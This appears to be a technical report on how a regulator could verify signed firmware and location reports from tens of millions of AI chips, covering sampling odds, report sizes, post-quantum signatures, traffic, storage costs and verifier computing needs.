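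The training runs that matter to a regulator last for days or weeks, so a developer can't easily hide one between snapshots taken about once an hour at unpredictable times. Suppose a cluster spends 10% of its time on an undeclared job, and the verifier takes 24 snapshots a day at random moments. The chance that all 24 miss the job is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. After two days, the chance that every snapshot has missed it is below 1%.

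A chip could also record its workload every minute but send the records together once a day under one signature. The regulator would see the same detail, up to a day later. Sending each record immediately makes sense only if somebody is ready to act on it within minutes, and a government agency rarely would be. Reporting every minute is therefore best treated as a stress test of the verifier.

### Checking a random sample

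The verifier could challenge a random sample of chips instead of collecting reports from every one. Suppose it challenges each chip with a probability of 1% each day, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 chips. The chance that it challenges at least one of them on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. For a fleet of 50 million chips, this takes about 500,000 challenges a day, or about six a second.

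Smaller thefts take longer to find.

| Chips diverted | Chance of challenging at least one within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Sampling is much better at detecting that a theft has happened than at finding every stolen chip. On average, 100 days pass before the verifier challenges any particular chip. Half the stolen chips would go unchallenged for 69 days or more, and about 2.6% for over a year.

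If every chip instead reported on a fixed rota, once every 100 days, the number of messages would be the same, but the average delay would fall to 50 days and no chip could go longer than 100 days without reporting. However, owners would know when the next report was due and could restore a chip's approved firmware just before it. Rehman objects to "periodic" inspections under the Chip Security Act for the same reason, since an owner with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

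The percentages in the table also assume that the regulator recognises a stolen chip when it fails to respond. If 1% of chips are switched off for ordinary reasons, 500,000 challenges will get no response from about 5,000 of those chips and ten of the 1,000 stolen ones. The regulator could rule out theft for many of the unresponsive chips by challenging them again over the next few days.

Sampling works well for detecting large-scale smuggling or estimating how many chips run unapproved firmware. It can also test whether the totals a developer declares for individual chips match the chips' counters. It cannot replace licence renewals, because every chip needs its own licence. It also cannot quickly locate a particular stolen chip, or stop a training run at a limit, since most of the chips in the run might go unchallenged for months.

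### The resulting report rates

A regulator could also set different intervals for different chips. Huizenga's version of the Act would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company according to the risk of diversion. In a fleet of 50 million chips, if five million high-risk chips reported hourly and the rest reported daily, the verifier would receive about 1,900 reports a second. It would receive nearly 14,000 a second if every chip reported hourly.

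The table below uses the same reporting interval for every chip in the fleet, which is a simpler and more demanding assumption. Daily reports would be enough for location and firmware checks. Hourly reports, the main case, would also be frequent enough for most attempts to enforce a limit on computation.

| Reporting interval | 20 million chips | 50 million chips | 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
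| Daily | 231 a second | 579 a second | 1,157 a second |
| Hourly | 5,556 a second | 13,889 a second | 27,778 a second |
| Every minute | 333,000 a second | 833,000 a second | 1.67 million a second |

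## What one report weighs, and the traffic and storage that follow

The load formulas used a placeholder report size of 10,000 bytes (10 KB), which is about the size of a report from an Nvidia Hopper GPU with its certificates. Post-quantum signatures, which should withstand quantum computers, would increase that to about 50 KB. In the first week of December 2026, the US government and several large technology companies called for a faster switch to these signatures.

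### Inside a Hopper GPU's report

Nvidia's GPUs report on their firmware through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF. A user on Nvidia's developer forum outlines the exchange in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver passes the verifier's request to a control processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The software fetches the GPU's certificates separately.

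Public specifications for Hopper's security features are lacking, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered sources to piece together how they work. For the same reason, the sizes below combine field lengths from the SPDM standard (DMTF's *DSP0274 1.4.0*) with limits set in published software. They assume 64 measurements.

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Copy of the verifier's request, with its 32-byte nonce | 37 |
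| Header of the reply | 8 |
| 64 measurements of 55 bytes each | 3,520 |
| A second nonce, from the GPU | 32 |
| Other data, such as the driver version | up to 1,026 |
| Signature | 96 |
| **Signed part** | **up to 4,719** |
| Five certificates | up to 5,120 |
| **Total** | **up to 9,839** |

The report includes a copy of the request because the signature covers both the request and the reply. Each measurement consists of a 48-byte hash and seven bytes for its number, type and length. The limit on other data comes from the SPDM definitions in QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computers. The limit on certificates comes from NVIDIA's programming documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate*.

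The five certificates are, in order, Nvidia's root, one for the Hopper family, one for the factory's signing service, one for the individual GPU, and one for the firmware that signs the GPU's reports. The verifier already trusts the root, so the first time it verifies a GPU it has to check five signatures, four on certificates and one on the report. The load formulas assumed four in total.

The number of measurements is the least certain figure, but it can't change the total much. Nvidia's management library reserves 8,192 bytes for the signed part, so even if that space were full, the report would total only 13.3 KB. Encoding the report as text, as many web services do, would add a third to its size.

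AMD's server processors use a different format, SEV-SNP, to report on protected virtual machines. The signed report is always 1,184 bytes, mainly because it has a single 48-byte hash of the virtual machine's starting state instead of a long list of measurements like Hopper's. Three certificates bring the total to about 6 KB, but the machine doesn't have to send them because the verifier can download the chip's certificate from AMD using an ID number in the report.

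### The connection around it

If a machine opens a new encrypted connection for every report, the two sides first exchange keys and the server sends its own certificates. This typically takes a few kilobytes, most of them sent by the server. Post-quantum key exchange adds about 2.3 KB. If the machine sends all its reports over one open connection, the overhead falls to a few hundred bytes per report.

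Checking for revoked certificates can also create traffic. Nvidia's verification software queries an online service to check whether each certificate is still valid, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the responses among the recorded results. A large verifier would keep each response until it expired instead of repeating the query for every report.

The traffic figures below leave out all of this and assume that machines reuse their connections.

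### Why the switch to post-quantum signatures is speeding up

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The NSA and two other agencies explained that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and five other companies backed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

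Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both companies plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

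Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or said what an attack would cost. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that that statement seems to refer to other research, which Anthropic had already published.

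The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes the widely used elliptic curve P-256 but excludes RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384. Valsorda (2026) concludes from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without any new attack.

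Browser makers' decisions favour Valsorda's reading. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 for the intermediate certificates that vouch for websites, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA there. Before this month, cryptographers rated P-256 as the stronger of the two, and the NSA's old list would not explain why Chrome now treats it as the weaker.

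### What this means for AI chips

Hopper GPUs sign with P-384, and NVIDIA (2025) lists the same curve for its network devices. The NSA still accepts P-384 as a minimum where operators can't yet use post-quantum signatures. Nothing disclosed so far suggests that anyone can forge a GPU's report.

The server around the GPU may be more exposed. Many servers prove their identity with a TPM, a small security chip on the motherboard. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA.

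An attack on a signature algorithm would let someone calculate a private key from the public key in a certificate. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, so a mathematical attack on a single chip's key adds little danger if it costs more than that. A manufacturer's root key is worth far more, because its holder could issue certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. A smuggler could then replace the reports from a missing shipment with forged ones.

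Valsorda regards P-384 as a stopgap, but chips sold in 2026 may run until 2032. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move the signatures on their most important systems to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition and reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A regulator that started in 2028 would be unwise to build a service around P-384 alone.

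The replacement would most likely be ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, found that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the transition, but with the highest security level each application can support and with systems that can change algorithms quickly. Anthropic said the weaknesses it and OpenAI are keeping secret are unrelated to the lattice results.

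ML-DSA-87 has the highest security level and the largest signatures of the three ML-DSA versions. The NSA already requires it for national security systems.

### Whether chips can sign with ML-DSA yet

No AI accelerator on the market appears to sign its reports with ML-DSA, although version 1.4 of SPDM allows it. Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia develop together, has included ML-DSA hardware since version 2.0. But owners get a new security block only when they buy new chips, and Nvidia still lists P-384 signatures and SPDM 1.1 for parts of its switch systems.

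A manufacturer might use a firmware update to add ML-DSA to chips already installed. The GPU would generate a new key pair and sign the new public key once with its old P-384 key. The verifier would check that signature and enter the new key in its register. This works only while P-384 is still trustworthy, which is a reason to do it early. It also depends on the GPU protecting the new key as well as it protects the old one. The permanent code that starts the chip would still use the old algorithm.

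### The size of a post-quantum report

A Hopper-style report contains five public keys and six signatures, one on each certificate and one on the report. The table below shows how replacing them all changes the total. FIPS 204, NIST's standard for ML-DSA, specifies the sizes in the last three rows.

| Algorithm | Signature | Public key | Signed part only | With all five certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
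| ECDSA with P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 4.7 KB | 9.8 KB |
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | 5.0 KB | 13.0 KB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 7.0 KB | 29.9 KB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 7.9 KB | 38.4 KB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes | 9.3 KB | 49.5 KB |

With ML-DSA-87, the certificates account for about 40 KB of the 49.5 KB.

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that breaking one is not enough to forge a signature. Pairing ML-DSA with P-384 would add about 1 KB to the report. Using a common version of SLH-DSA instead of P-384 would bring the report to about 229 KB, because it would add six signatures of 29,792 bytes each. SLH-DSA is a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions.

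### Traffic

The table gives average incoming traffic at 10 KB per report. At 50 KB every figure is five times as large.

| Reporting interval | 20 million chips | 50 million chips | 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19 Mbit/s | 46 Mbit/s | 93 Mbit/s |
| Hourly | 0.44 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s | 2.2 Gbit/s |
| Every minute | 27 Gbit/s | 67 Gbit/s | 133 Gbit/s |

In the main case, 50 million chips report hourly and the regulator receives 1.1 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), roughly the capacity of one fast home fibre connection. Post-quantum signatures raise this to 5.6 Gbit/s, which an ordinary server's network card can handle. If the same chips reported every minute with post-quantum signatures, they would send 333 Gbit/s. That is a lot for a government agency, but the supervised racks contain network cards rated at 400 Gbit/s each, usually one for every GPU.

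For the owner of a chip the traffic is trivial. Sending 50 KB an hour averages 111 bits a second.

If every CPU, switch chip and network adapter in an NVL72 rack also reported, the rack would send 3.25 reports per GPU. Traffic in the main case would then rise to at most 3.6 Gbit/s with today's signatures, or 18 Gbit/s with ML-DSA-87. The real figures would probably be lower, since smaller parts have less firmware to measure.

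### Keeping the certificates at the verifier

A chip's certificates rarely change, so it doesn't need to send them every hour. SPDM already has separate commands for fetching certificates and measurements. The documentation for Google Cloud's attestation service also lists the GPU's report and its certificate chain as separate optional fields.

The verifier could store each chip's certificates when the chip first reports and afterwards request only the signed part. In the main case, this would cut traffic from 1.1 to 0.52 Gbit/s with P-384, and from 5.6 to 1.0 Gbit/s with ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA-87 reports without certificates would be slightly smaller than today's reports with certificates. Even the SLH-DSA hybrid would need only about 4.3 Gbit/s.

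Storing a complete ML-DSA-87 chain for each of 50 million chips would take 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The true figure would be smaller because chips share the upper certificates.

The stored copy of the certificate chain can go out of date. On Nvidia's GPUs the last certificate relates to the firmware, so an update may replace it. The verifier can use an SPDM command to request a 48-byte hash of the current chain and compare it with the hash of its stored copy before deciding whether to download the certificates again. If an update made all 50 million chips send complete chains over one day, the extra traffic would average less than 0.2 Gbit/s.

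SPDM also lets a device answer a challenge with a single hash summarising all its measurements, which shrinks a P-384 reply to about 230 bytes plus any other data. If the hash does not match, the verifier cannot tell which piece of firmware caused the mismatch and has to request the full list. The saving is proportionally smaller with ML-DSA-87, because the signature alone takes 4.6 KB.

### What the regulator keeps

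In the main case, the verifier receives 438 billion reports a year. The storage they need depends on what an auditor might later have to prove.

| Kept for each report | One year, P-384 | One year, ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report with certificates | 4.4 PB | 22 PB |
| Only the parts that change | 88 TB | 2.1 PB |
| A 200-byte result | 88 TB | 88 TB |
| A 32-byte hash | 14 TB | 14 TB |

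Storing whole reports lets an auditor repeat every check. If a manufacturer later discovered a flaw in an approved firmware version, the regulator could look up which chips had run it and when. It could also show a court that a particular chip's key had signed a particular statement. To prove when the key signed it, the regulator would need its own record of when it issued the nonce.

Nearly everything in a whole report, however, repeats the chip's previous one, because its certificates and firmware hashes usually stay the same from one hour to the next. The two nonces and the signature change, and together they take 160 bytes with P-384. Another 40 bytes leave room for the chip's identity, the time and a counter reading. If the regulator keeps these 200 bytes and one copy of everything else, it can rebuild the original report exactly and check the signature again. This reduces a 4.4 PB archive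 to 88 TB without losing any evidence. With ML-DSA-87 the reduction is only about tenfold, because each new signature takes 4,627 bytes and doesn't compress.

A 200-byte result records the verifier's conclusion. An auditor can use it to find chips that failed or stopped reporting, but has to trust that the verifier checked properly. If the verifier had a bug for six months, nobody could later identify the reports it had wrongly passed. The result would also have to be compact, because Nvidia's service returns a long list of separate findings on certificates, revocation and measurements, which would take far more than 200 bytes if stored as text.

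Hashes in a tamper-evident log protect against a dishonest or hacked regulator. The regulator combines the hashes of all the reports from one hour in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. Changing any report afterwards would produce a hash that doesn't match the published one. To prove that a report was among the hour's 50 million, the regulator supplies the 26 hashes needed to recompute the published hash from that report, which total 832 bytes.

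The log does not contain the reports, so someone else has to keep them. The law could require each chip's owner to store its reports and produce them on request, and the log would show whether the owner had altered any. An owner might claim to have lost an unfavorable report, but the hash would still prove that it had existed. Owners would also need to check that their own reports are in the log, because the log alone would not reveal a report that the regulator never entered.

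A log would become more valuable if P-384 were ever broken. Anyone could then forge a report that looked several years old, and the archived signatures would prove little by themselves. A hash published before the break would still show that a report was genuine, as long as the hash function remained secure. A regulator starting with P-384 chips has good reason to publish hashes from the first day, since doing so costs almost nothing.

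The regulator could also combine these methods. It might keep whole reports for 90 days, long enough to investigate most failures, and then reduce them to results and hashes. With ML-DSA-87, it would hold about 5.4 PB of whole reports at any time.

### What storage and traffic cost

Amazon has long charged about $0.021 per gigabyte per month for large amounts of standard cloud storage, and about $0.001 for its cheapest archive, from which retrieval takes hours. The table applies these prices to the main case for a regulator that always holds the past year's data.

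| Kept for one year | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports, P-384 | $1.1 million | $53,000 |
| Whole reports, ML-DSA-87 | $5.5 million | $260,000 |
| Changing parts only, ML-DSA-87 | $520,000 | $25,000 |
| 200-byte results | $22,000 | $1,100 |

Amazon also charges for each file it stores, about $5 per million for standard storage. Saving every report as a separate file would add $2.2 million a year in charges, twice the cost of storing the P-384 reports themselves. Putting a thousand reports in each file would reduce the charge to about $2,200.

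Large cloud companies generally don't charge for incoming data, so receiving the reports is free. Outgoing data costs up to $0.09 a gigabyte. If the verifier sends 500 bytes per exchange, for the nonce and an acknowledgement, the charge is about $20,000 a year. Opening a new connection for every report would cost more, because the server sends its certificates each time. ML-DSA-87 certificates would take about 20 KB per connection, and the charge could approach $800,000 a year.

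Storing full reports gets expensive only if chips report every minute. At that rate, fifty million chips would produce 263 PB a year with P-384 or 1,314 PB with ML-DSA-87, which would cost $66 million or $331 million to store at standard prices. Keeping only a 200-byte result from each report would cut either cost to $1.3 million.

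## The computing needed to verify reports

In the main case, where 50 million chips report hourly, half of one large server could check every signature. With today's P-384 signatures, the work takes 10 to 47 processor cores, depending on the software. If the verifier stores the results of its certificate checks, it needs 2 to 10 cores. A badly designed verifier could need thousands, mostly because it would spend its time waiting for other computers.

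### What each step costs

The table gives rough processor times for one Hopper-style report on a core running at 3 GHz, or three billion cycles a second.

| Step | Processor time | What the verifier may wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and store a nonce | a few microseconds | nothing outside its own memory |
| Open a secure connection | 0.13 ms, or almost none if the machine keeps one open | messages to and from the data centre |
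| Check four certificates | 2.7 ms, or a few microseconds with stored results | any certificate the chip did not send |
| Check for revocation | up to 2.7 ms, or a few microseconds with stored answers | the manufacturer's status service |
| Check the report's signature | 0.67 ms | nothing |
| Compare the measurements with reference values | a few microseconds | the manufacturer's reference service, for new firmware |
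| Write the record | 3 to 25 microseconds | disks and backup copies |
| Sign the result | about 0.06 ms | a hardware security module, if one holds the key |

Signature checks account for nearly all the processor time.

### How fast a core checks signatures

eBATS, a project that times public-key cryptography, counts the processor cycles that each operation takes. The counts below are from eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026), which covers the faster cores of a 2022 Intel Core i3-1215U laptop processor, tested with the June 2026 version of the project's SUPERCOP software. Dividing three billion by each count gives the speed at 3 GHz.

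| Algorithm | Cycles per check | Checks per core per second at 3 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 74,285 | 40,400 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | 272,321 | 11,000 |
| ECDSA with P-384 | 2,014,300 | 1,490 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 71,862 | 41,700 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 118,677 | 25,300 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 190,848 | 15,700 |

The ECDSA figures are for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. For ML-DSA, eBATS tested Dilithium, the design that NIST standardized as ML-DSA. All the tests used a 59-byte message. Hashing a 4.7 KB report would add roughly 20,000 cycles, or 1% of a P-384 check and about 10% of an ML-DSA-87 check.

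On these figures, post-quantum signatures would make the verifier's work much lighter, since an ML-DSA-87 check takes less than a tenth as long as a P-384 check. But that depends on software tuned for the processor. synta's *X.509 PKI Pipeline (x509bench)* benchmarked an open-source certificate library using OpenSSL on an Intel i7-12800H laptop in April 2026. With 16 threads, the laptop checked 120,800 P-256 certificates a second but only 44,200 with ML-DSA-65, or about 7,600 and 2,800 per thread. P-256 was therefore 2.7 times as fast as ML-DSA-65 in this test, although ML-DSA-65 was 2.3 times as fast as P-256 in the eBATS test.

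The likely reason is that SUPERCOP tries several implementations of each algorithm and reports the fastest, while OpenSSL's ML-DSA code is newer and less optimised. The synta benchmark did not include ML-DSA-87, but if ML-DSA-87 is slower than ML-DSA-65 by the same proportion as in the eBATS figures, OpenSSL would manage about 1,700 checks per thread per second, slightly more than the eBATS speed for P-384. So even with less optimised software, moving from P-384 to ML-DSA-87 should not increase the number of cores needed.

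The code around the signature check also affects speed. The synta developers cut the time to check an ML-DSA-65 certificate by 27% by calling OpenSSL's functions more directly. When they replaced OpenSSL with another library, NSS, the same laptop checked only 22,500 P-256 certificates a second.

### Why P-384 is so much slower than P-256

Part of the gap comes from the mathematics of checking an ECDSA signature. A computer performs a series of steps on points of the curve, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to the length of the numbers involved. P-384 uses numbers 1.5 times as long as P-256 does, so it needs about 1.5 times as many steps.

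Each step also takes longer with P-384. A processor handles large numbers in 64-bit pieces, four for a P-256 number and six for a P-384 number. Multiplying two numbers the simple way means multiplying every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 16 small multiplications for P-256 and 36 for P-384. With 1.5 times as many steps, each 2.25 times as long, P-384 should take about 3.4 times as long overall.

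In the table, P-384 is 7.4 times as slow as P-256. eBATS found almost the same ratio, 7.5, on a 2012 Intel laptop processor, so the extra factor of two isn't specific to one machine. It comes from programming effort. Most websites that use elliptic curves use P-256, so programmers have spent years hand-tuning code for it. Romaszewicz and Srivastava (2020), in *ECDSA signature verification*, discussed the same problem in the Go programming language, which had processor-specific code for P-256 that ran about as fast as OpenSSL's. For P-384, Romaszewicz found the C libraries much faster than Go.

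OpenSSL had a similar gap until 2023, when it adopted a patch by McLure that more than doubled the speed of P-384 checks and made signing about 5.5 times as fast. After every multiplication, the software has to divide the result by a fixed prime number and keep the remainder. The P-384 prime has a special form that allows a shortcut using mostly additions and subtractions, and the patch uses it instead of a general-purpose method. OpenSSL leaves this code out unless whoever compiles the library switches on an option, and the eBATS figures probably come from a version without it.

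Other libraries are faster still. *p384-ecdsa-verify/aws-lc-rs*, a benchmark of Amazon's AWS-LC library, recorded about 6,800 P-384 checks a second on an x86 processor and 6,500 on an Arm processor. A regulator could therefore cut the computing needed for P-384 checks by more than three-quarters by choosing a different free library.

The regulator could also calculate a table of values for a public key once and reuse it for later checks with that key. wolfSSL, which sells a competing library, reported that this raised its speed from 6,025 to 14,384 P-384 checks a second. Storing a table for each of 50 million chips would take a lot of memory, but the method would suit the manufacturer's few shared keys.

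### Storing the results of certificate checks

The verifier can avoid rechecking the same four certificates with every report by keeping a short entry for each chip, with its public key, a hash of its certificate chain, the expiry date and the result of the check. When the next report arrives, the verifier compares the hash and then checks only the report's own signature. At 200 bytes per chip, entries for 50 million chips take up 10 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. ML-DSA-87 keys are larger and would raise the total to about 135 GB, which still fits in a large server's memory.

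Registering the whole fleet takes little computing. Many chips share the upper certificates, so each chip adds only three checks: its own certificate, its firmware certificate, and its first report. For 50 million chips that is 150 million checks, which would take a single core 28 hours at the slow P-384 speed. If a firmware update replaced the last certificate in every chip's chain, checking the replacements would take that core just over nine hours.

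Storing the results of certificate checks creates two new risks. First, if a manufacturer revokes a shared certificate, the verifier has to find and delete every entry that depends on it, or chips with untrustworthy keys will keep passing. Second, someone who can write to the store can add entries for chips that don't exist, without forging any signature. The regulator could guard against the second risk by rechecking a random sample of complete certificate chains every day.

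### Cores, servers and rent

In the main case, 13,889 reports arrive every second. The verifier must do 69,444 signature checks a second if it checks all five signatures for each report, or 13,889 if it checks only the one on the report. The most demanding case, 100 million chips reporting every minute, multiplies both numbers by 120.

| Algorithm and software | Main case, all five checks | Main case, report only | 100 million chips every minute, all five | 100 million chips every minute, report only |
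|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-384, OpenSSL at the eBATS speed | 47 cores | 10 | 5,600 | 1,100 |
| P-384, AWS-LC | 11 | 3 | 1,200 | 240 |
| ML-DSA-87, OpenSSL (estimate) | 41 | 9 | 4,900 | 970 |
| ML-DSA-87, tuned software | 5 | 1 | 530 | 110 |

The estimate for ML-DSA-87 in OpenSSL counts threads rather than cores. A core that runs two threads at once might do somewhat better.

Amazon has charged about $8.57 an hour for a C7i server with 96 physical cores. Without any discount, that is about $75,000 a year, or $780 per core. At this price, 47 cores cost about $37,000 a year and ten cost about $7,800.

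Reporting every minute costs more but is still affordable. With 100 million chips and the slowest software in the table, the regulator would need 59 of these servers, at $4.4 million a year. Storing the certificate results would cut that to 12 servers and $900,000. With AWS-LC as well, three servers would be enough.

Two of the complications from earlier sections change the main case only modestly. If every CPU, switch chip and network adapter in the NVL72 racks reported too, there would be 3.25 times as many reports, and checking one signature on each would take about 30 cores at the slow P-384 speed. Checking hybrid reports, which carry both ML-DSA-87 and P-384 signatures, takes between 11 and 18 cores, depending on the ML-DSA software. The more cautious hybrid with SLH-DSA would add about 21 cores to those needed for ML-DSA, because eBATS lists a check with one version of SPHINCS+, the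 forerunner of SLH-DSA, at about 4.5 million cycles.

### Connections, reference values and records

Nonces take very little computing to create, and the verifier can reject a junk message within microseconds by looking up its nonce before checking any signatures. If it checked signatures first, an attacker could make it spend more than three milliseconds on each junk message.

Opening a connection takes more work, because it involves a key exchange and a signature from the server. The *OpenSSL Performance Benchmark* (2026) gives about 16,000 P-256 key exchanges a second. wolfSSL's *Post-Quantum Benchmark Comparison* measured 55,855 operations a second in OpenSSL 3.5 for the server's part of ML-KEM-768, the post-quantum key exchange. If every report in the main case came over a new connection that used both key exchanges and a P-256 signature from the server, opening the connections would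 take just under two cores.

Signing each new connection with ML-DSA would take more computing, because ML-DSA signing is slower than checking. The synta benchmark measured OpenSSL at about 740 ML-DSA-65 signatures per thread per second. At that speed, the main case would need 19 threads for these signatures alone. Sending all of a data centre's reports over a few long-lived connections would avoid nearly all of this signing. Once a connection is open, it uses symmetric encryption, which the *OpenSSL Performance Benchmark* puts at about 1,000 times the speed of public-key operations.

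Reference values should rarely cause delay, because all chips with the same firmware share the same values. Nvidia runs a public service that lists its reference files by product and version, according to documentation on an IETF wiki. The entries cover GPU drivers and firmware as well as network cards and switches. A verifier can download each file once, check its signature and keep the hashes in memory.

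The verifier also has to record each report. In the synta benchmark, a simple SQLite database on the laptop wrote 311,600 records a second, each about 400 bytes, in batches of 1,024. With post-quantum records of about 3,700 bytes, it wrote 40,400 a second, which is still nearly three times what the main case needs. A real service would write more slowly, because it would copy each record to several machines before treating it as safe. If 100 million chips reported every minute, the regulator would have to divide the records among at least six such databases for the smaller records, or about 40 for the post-quantum ones.

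### Waiting for outside services

A verifier that contacts the manufacturer for every report will be slow however fast its processors are. Nvidia's own service works roughly this way. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and Nvidia, describe how it accepts a GPU's report, fetches the matching reference values from a second service, and uses a third to check whether the certificates are still valid.

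If a regulator did the same, it would send about 56,000 certificate queries a second in the main case. Each answer is signed, so the verifier would check nine signatures per report instead of five. The manufacturer might also refuse the traffic. NVIDIA announced that from August 2025 it would require customers to identify themselves with a key and would limit the rate of requests without one.

Storing the answers avoids most of this. If the verifier stored each answer about a chip's own certificate for a day, and each chip had two such certificates, it would send about 1,160 queries a second. The shared certificates would add almost no queries. Alternatively, the manufacturer could publish a signed list of all revoked certificates, and the regulator would download it every hour and search its own copy.

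Intel's Trust Authority service can check Nvidia GPU reports with its own verifier instead of forwarding them to Nvidia, though it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A regulator could do the same, and if it stored this data, it could keep checking reports during a short outage at Nvidia. The developers of Veraison, an open-source verifier, told the 2026 FOSDEM software conference that "caches are essential for performance" when verifiers collect data from manufacturers.

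Waiting takes up little processor time if the software can work on other reports meanwhile. If each report spends half a second waiting, about 6,900 reports would be in progress at any moment in the main case, and at 50 KB each they would occupy less than 350 MB of memory. But if each core handled one report at a time and sat idle during the wait, it would finish fewer than two reports a second, so the service would need about 7,000 cores.

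A delay of half a second also matters less to a regulator than to a cloud company, because a cloud customer's machine often can't start work until the verifier approves it. A regulator that receives hourly reports can let them queue for a few minutes without losing any information.

### How fast complete verifiers run

Nvidia and Intel do not appear to publish how many reports per second their services can check. Academic tests mostly measure how long it takes to check a single report, which shows which steps take the most time but not how many reports a busy server could handle.

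In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) timed an open-source verifier called Trustee on a 12-core Intel Xeon Silver 4510T. They compared its normal version with one that runs the hardware-specific checks in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the program but slows the cryptography. They ran most tests 100 times.

For AMD's SEV-SNP reports, the sandboxed verifier took about four times as long as the normal one when the certificate came with the report. When both had to download the certificate from AMD, the sandboxed verifier took only 2.7% longer. If the sandbox added the same delay in both tests, the normal verifier spent about 1% of its time in the second test checking the report and the rest downloading the certificate.

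Their results also give a rough idea of how much local work there is besides checking signatures. The sandbox made the hardware-specific step about eight times as slow but the whole process only four times as slow, so that step must have taken about 43% of the normal version's time. Almost all of that step was cryptography. The other 57% of the time was spent reading the request, comparing the contents with the regulator's or customer's policy, and signing the result.

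If a regulator's verifier had the same proportions, the ten cores for P-384 checks in the main case would become about 22. General-purpose verifiers also spend time converting data between formats, writing logs and evaluating rules that customers can change. A service built for a few report formats could skip much of this work.

None of these tests ran at close to 13,889 reports a second, so a regulator should leave a generous margin. If the whole service took ten times as much processor time as the signature checks, the main case with stored certificate results would need about 93 cores, which would still fit on one 96-core server. With the same allowance, 100 million chips reporting every minute would need 117 servers, costing about $8.8 million a year.

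The service should run on more than one machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, warns that a slow or failed verifier can bring down the services that depend on it, with possibly catastrophic results. This would apply if chips needed a fresh licence to keep running. If chips only sent reports, an outage would leave a gap in the records. Microsoft runs Azure Attestation in pairs of regions and switches requests to the second region if the first fails. Two full copies of the main-case service would cost about $150,000 a year at the generous estimate.

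### Signing the results

A regulator has to sign each conclusion only if others will rely on it, for example if a cloud company has to show that its chips passed. Nvidia's verifier returns signed tokens for this purpose, according to the company's *Introduction*.

In software, one core could sign every result in the main case, since *p384-ecdsa-sign/aws-lc-rs* recorded about 16,400 P-384 signatures a second. As with checking, speed depends on the library. In the eBATS tests, OpenSSL on a 2015 Intel Xeon took about 3.35 million cycles per P-384 signature, or only 895 signatures a second at 3 GHz. Tuned ML-DSA-87 software would make about 7,000 signatures a second on the same processor.

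But the regulator might not want to keep its signing key in an ordinary server's memory, because anyone who stole it could approve any chip. Organisations often keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the key. Each HSM can make only a limited number of signatures a second. Thales has rated the cheapest of its Luna 7 network modules at about 2,000 P-256 signatures a second and the fastest at about 20,000. Yubico's small USB module takes about 73 milliseconds per P-256 signature, so it can make roughly 14 a second.

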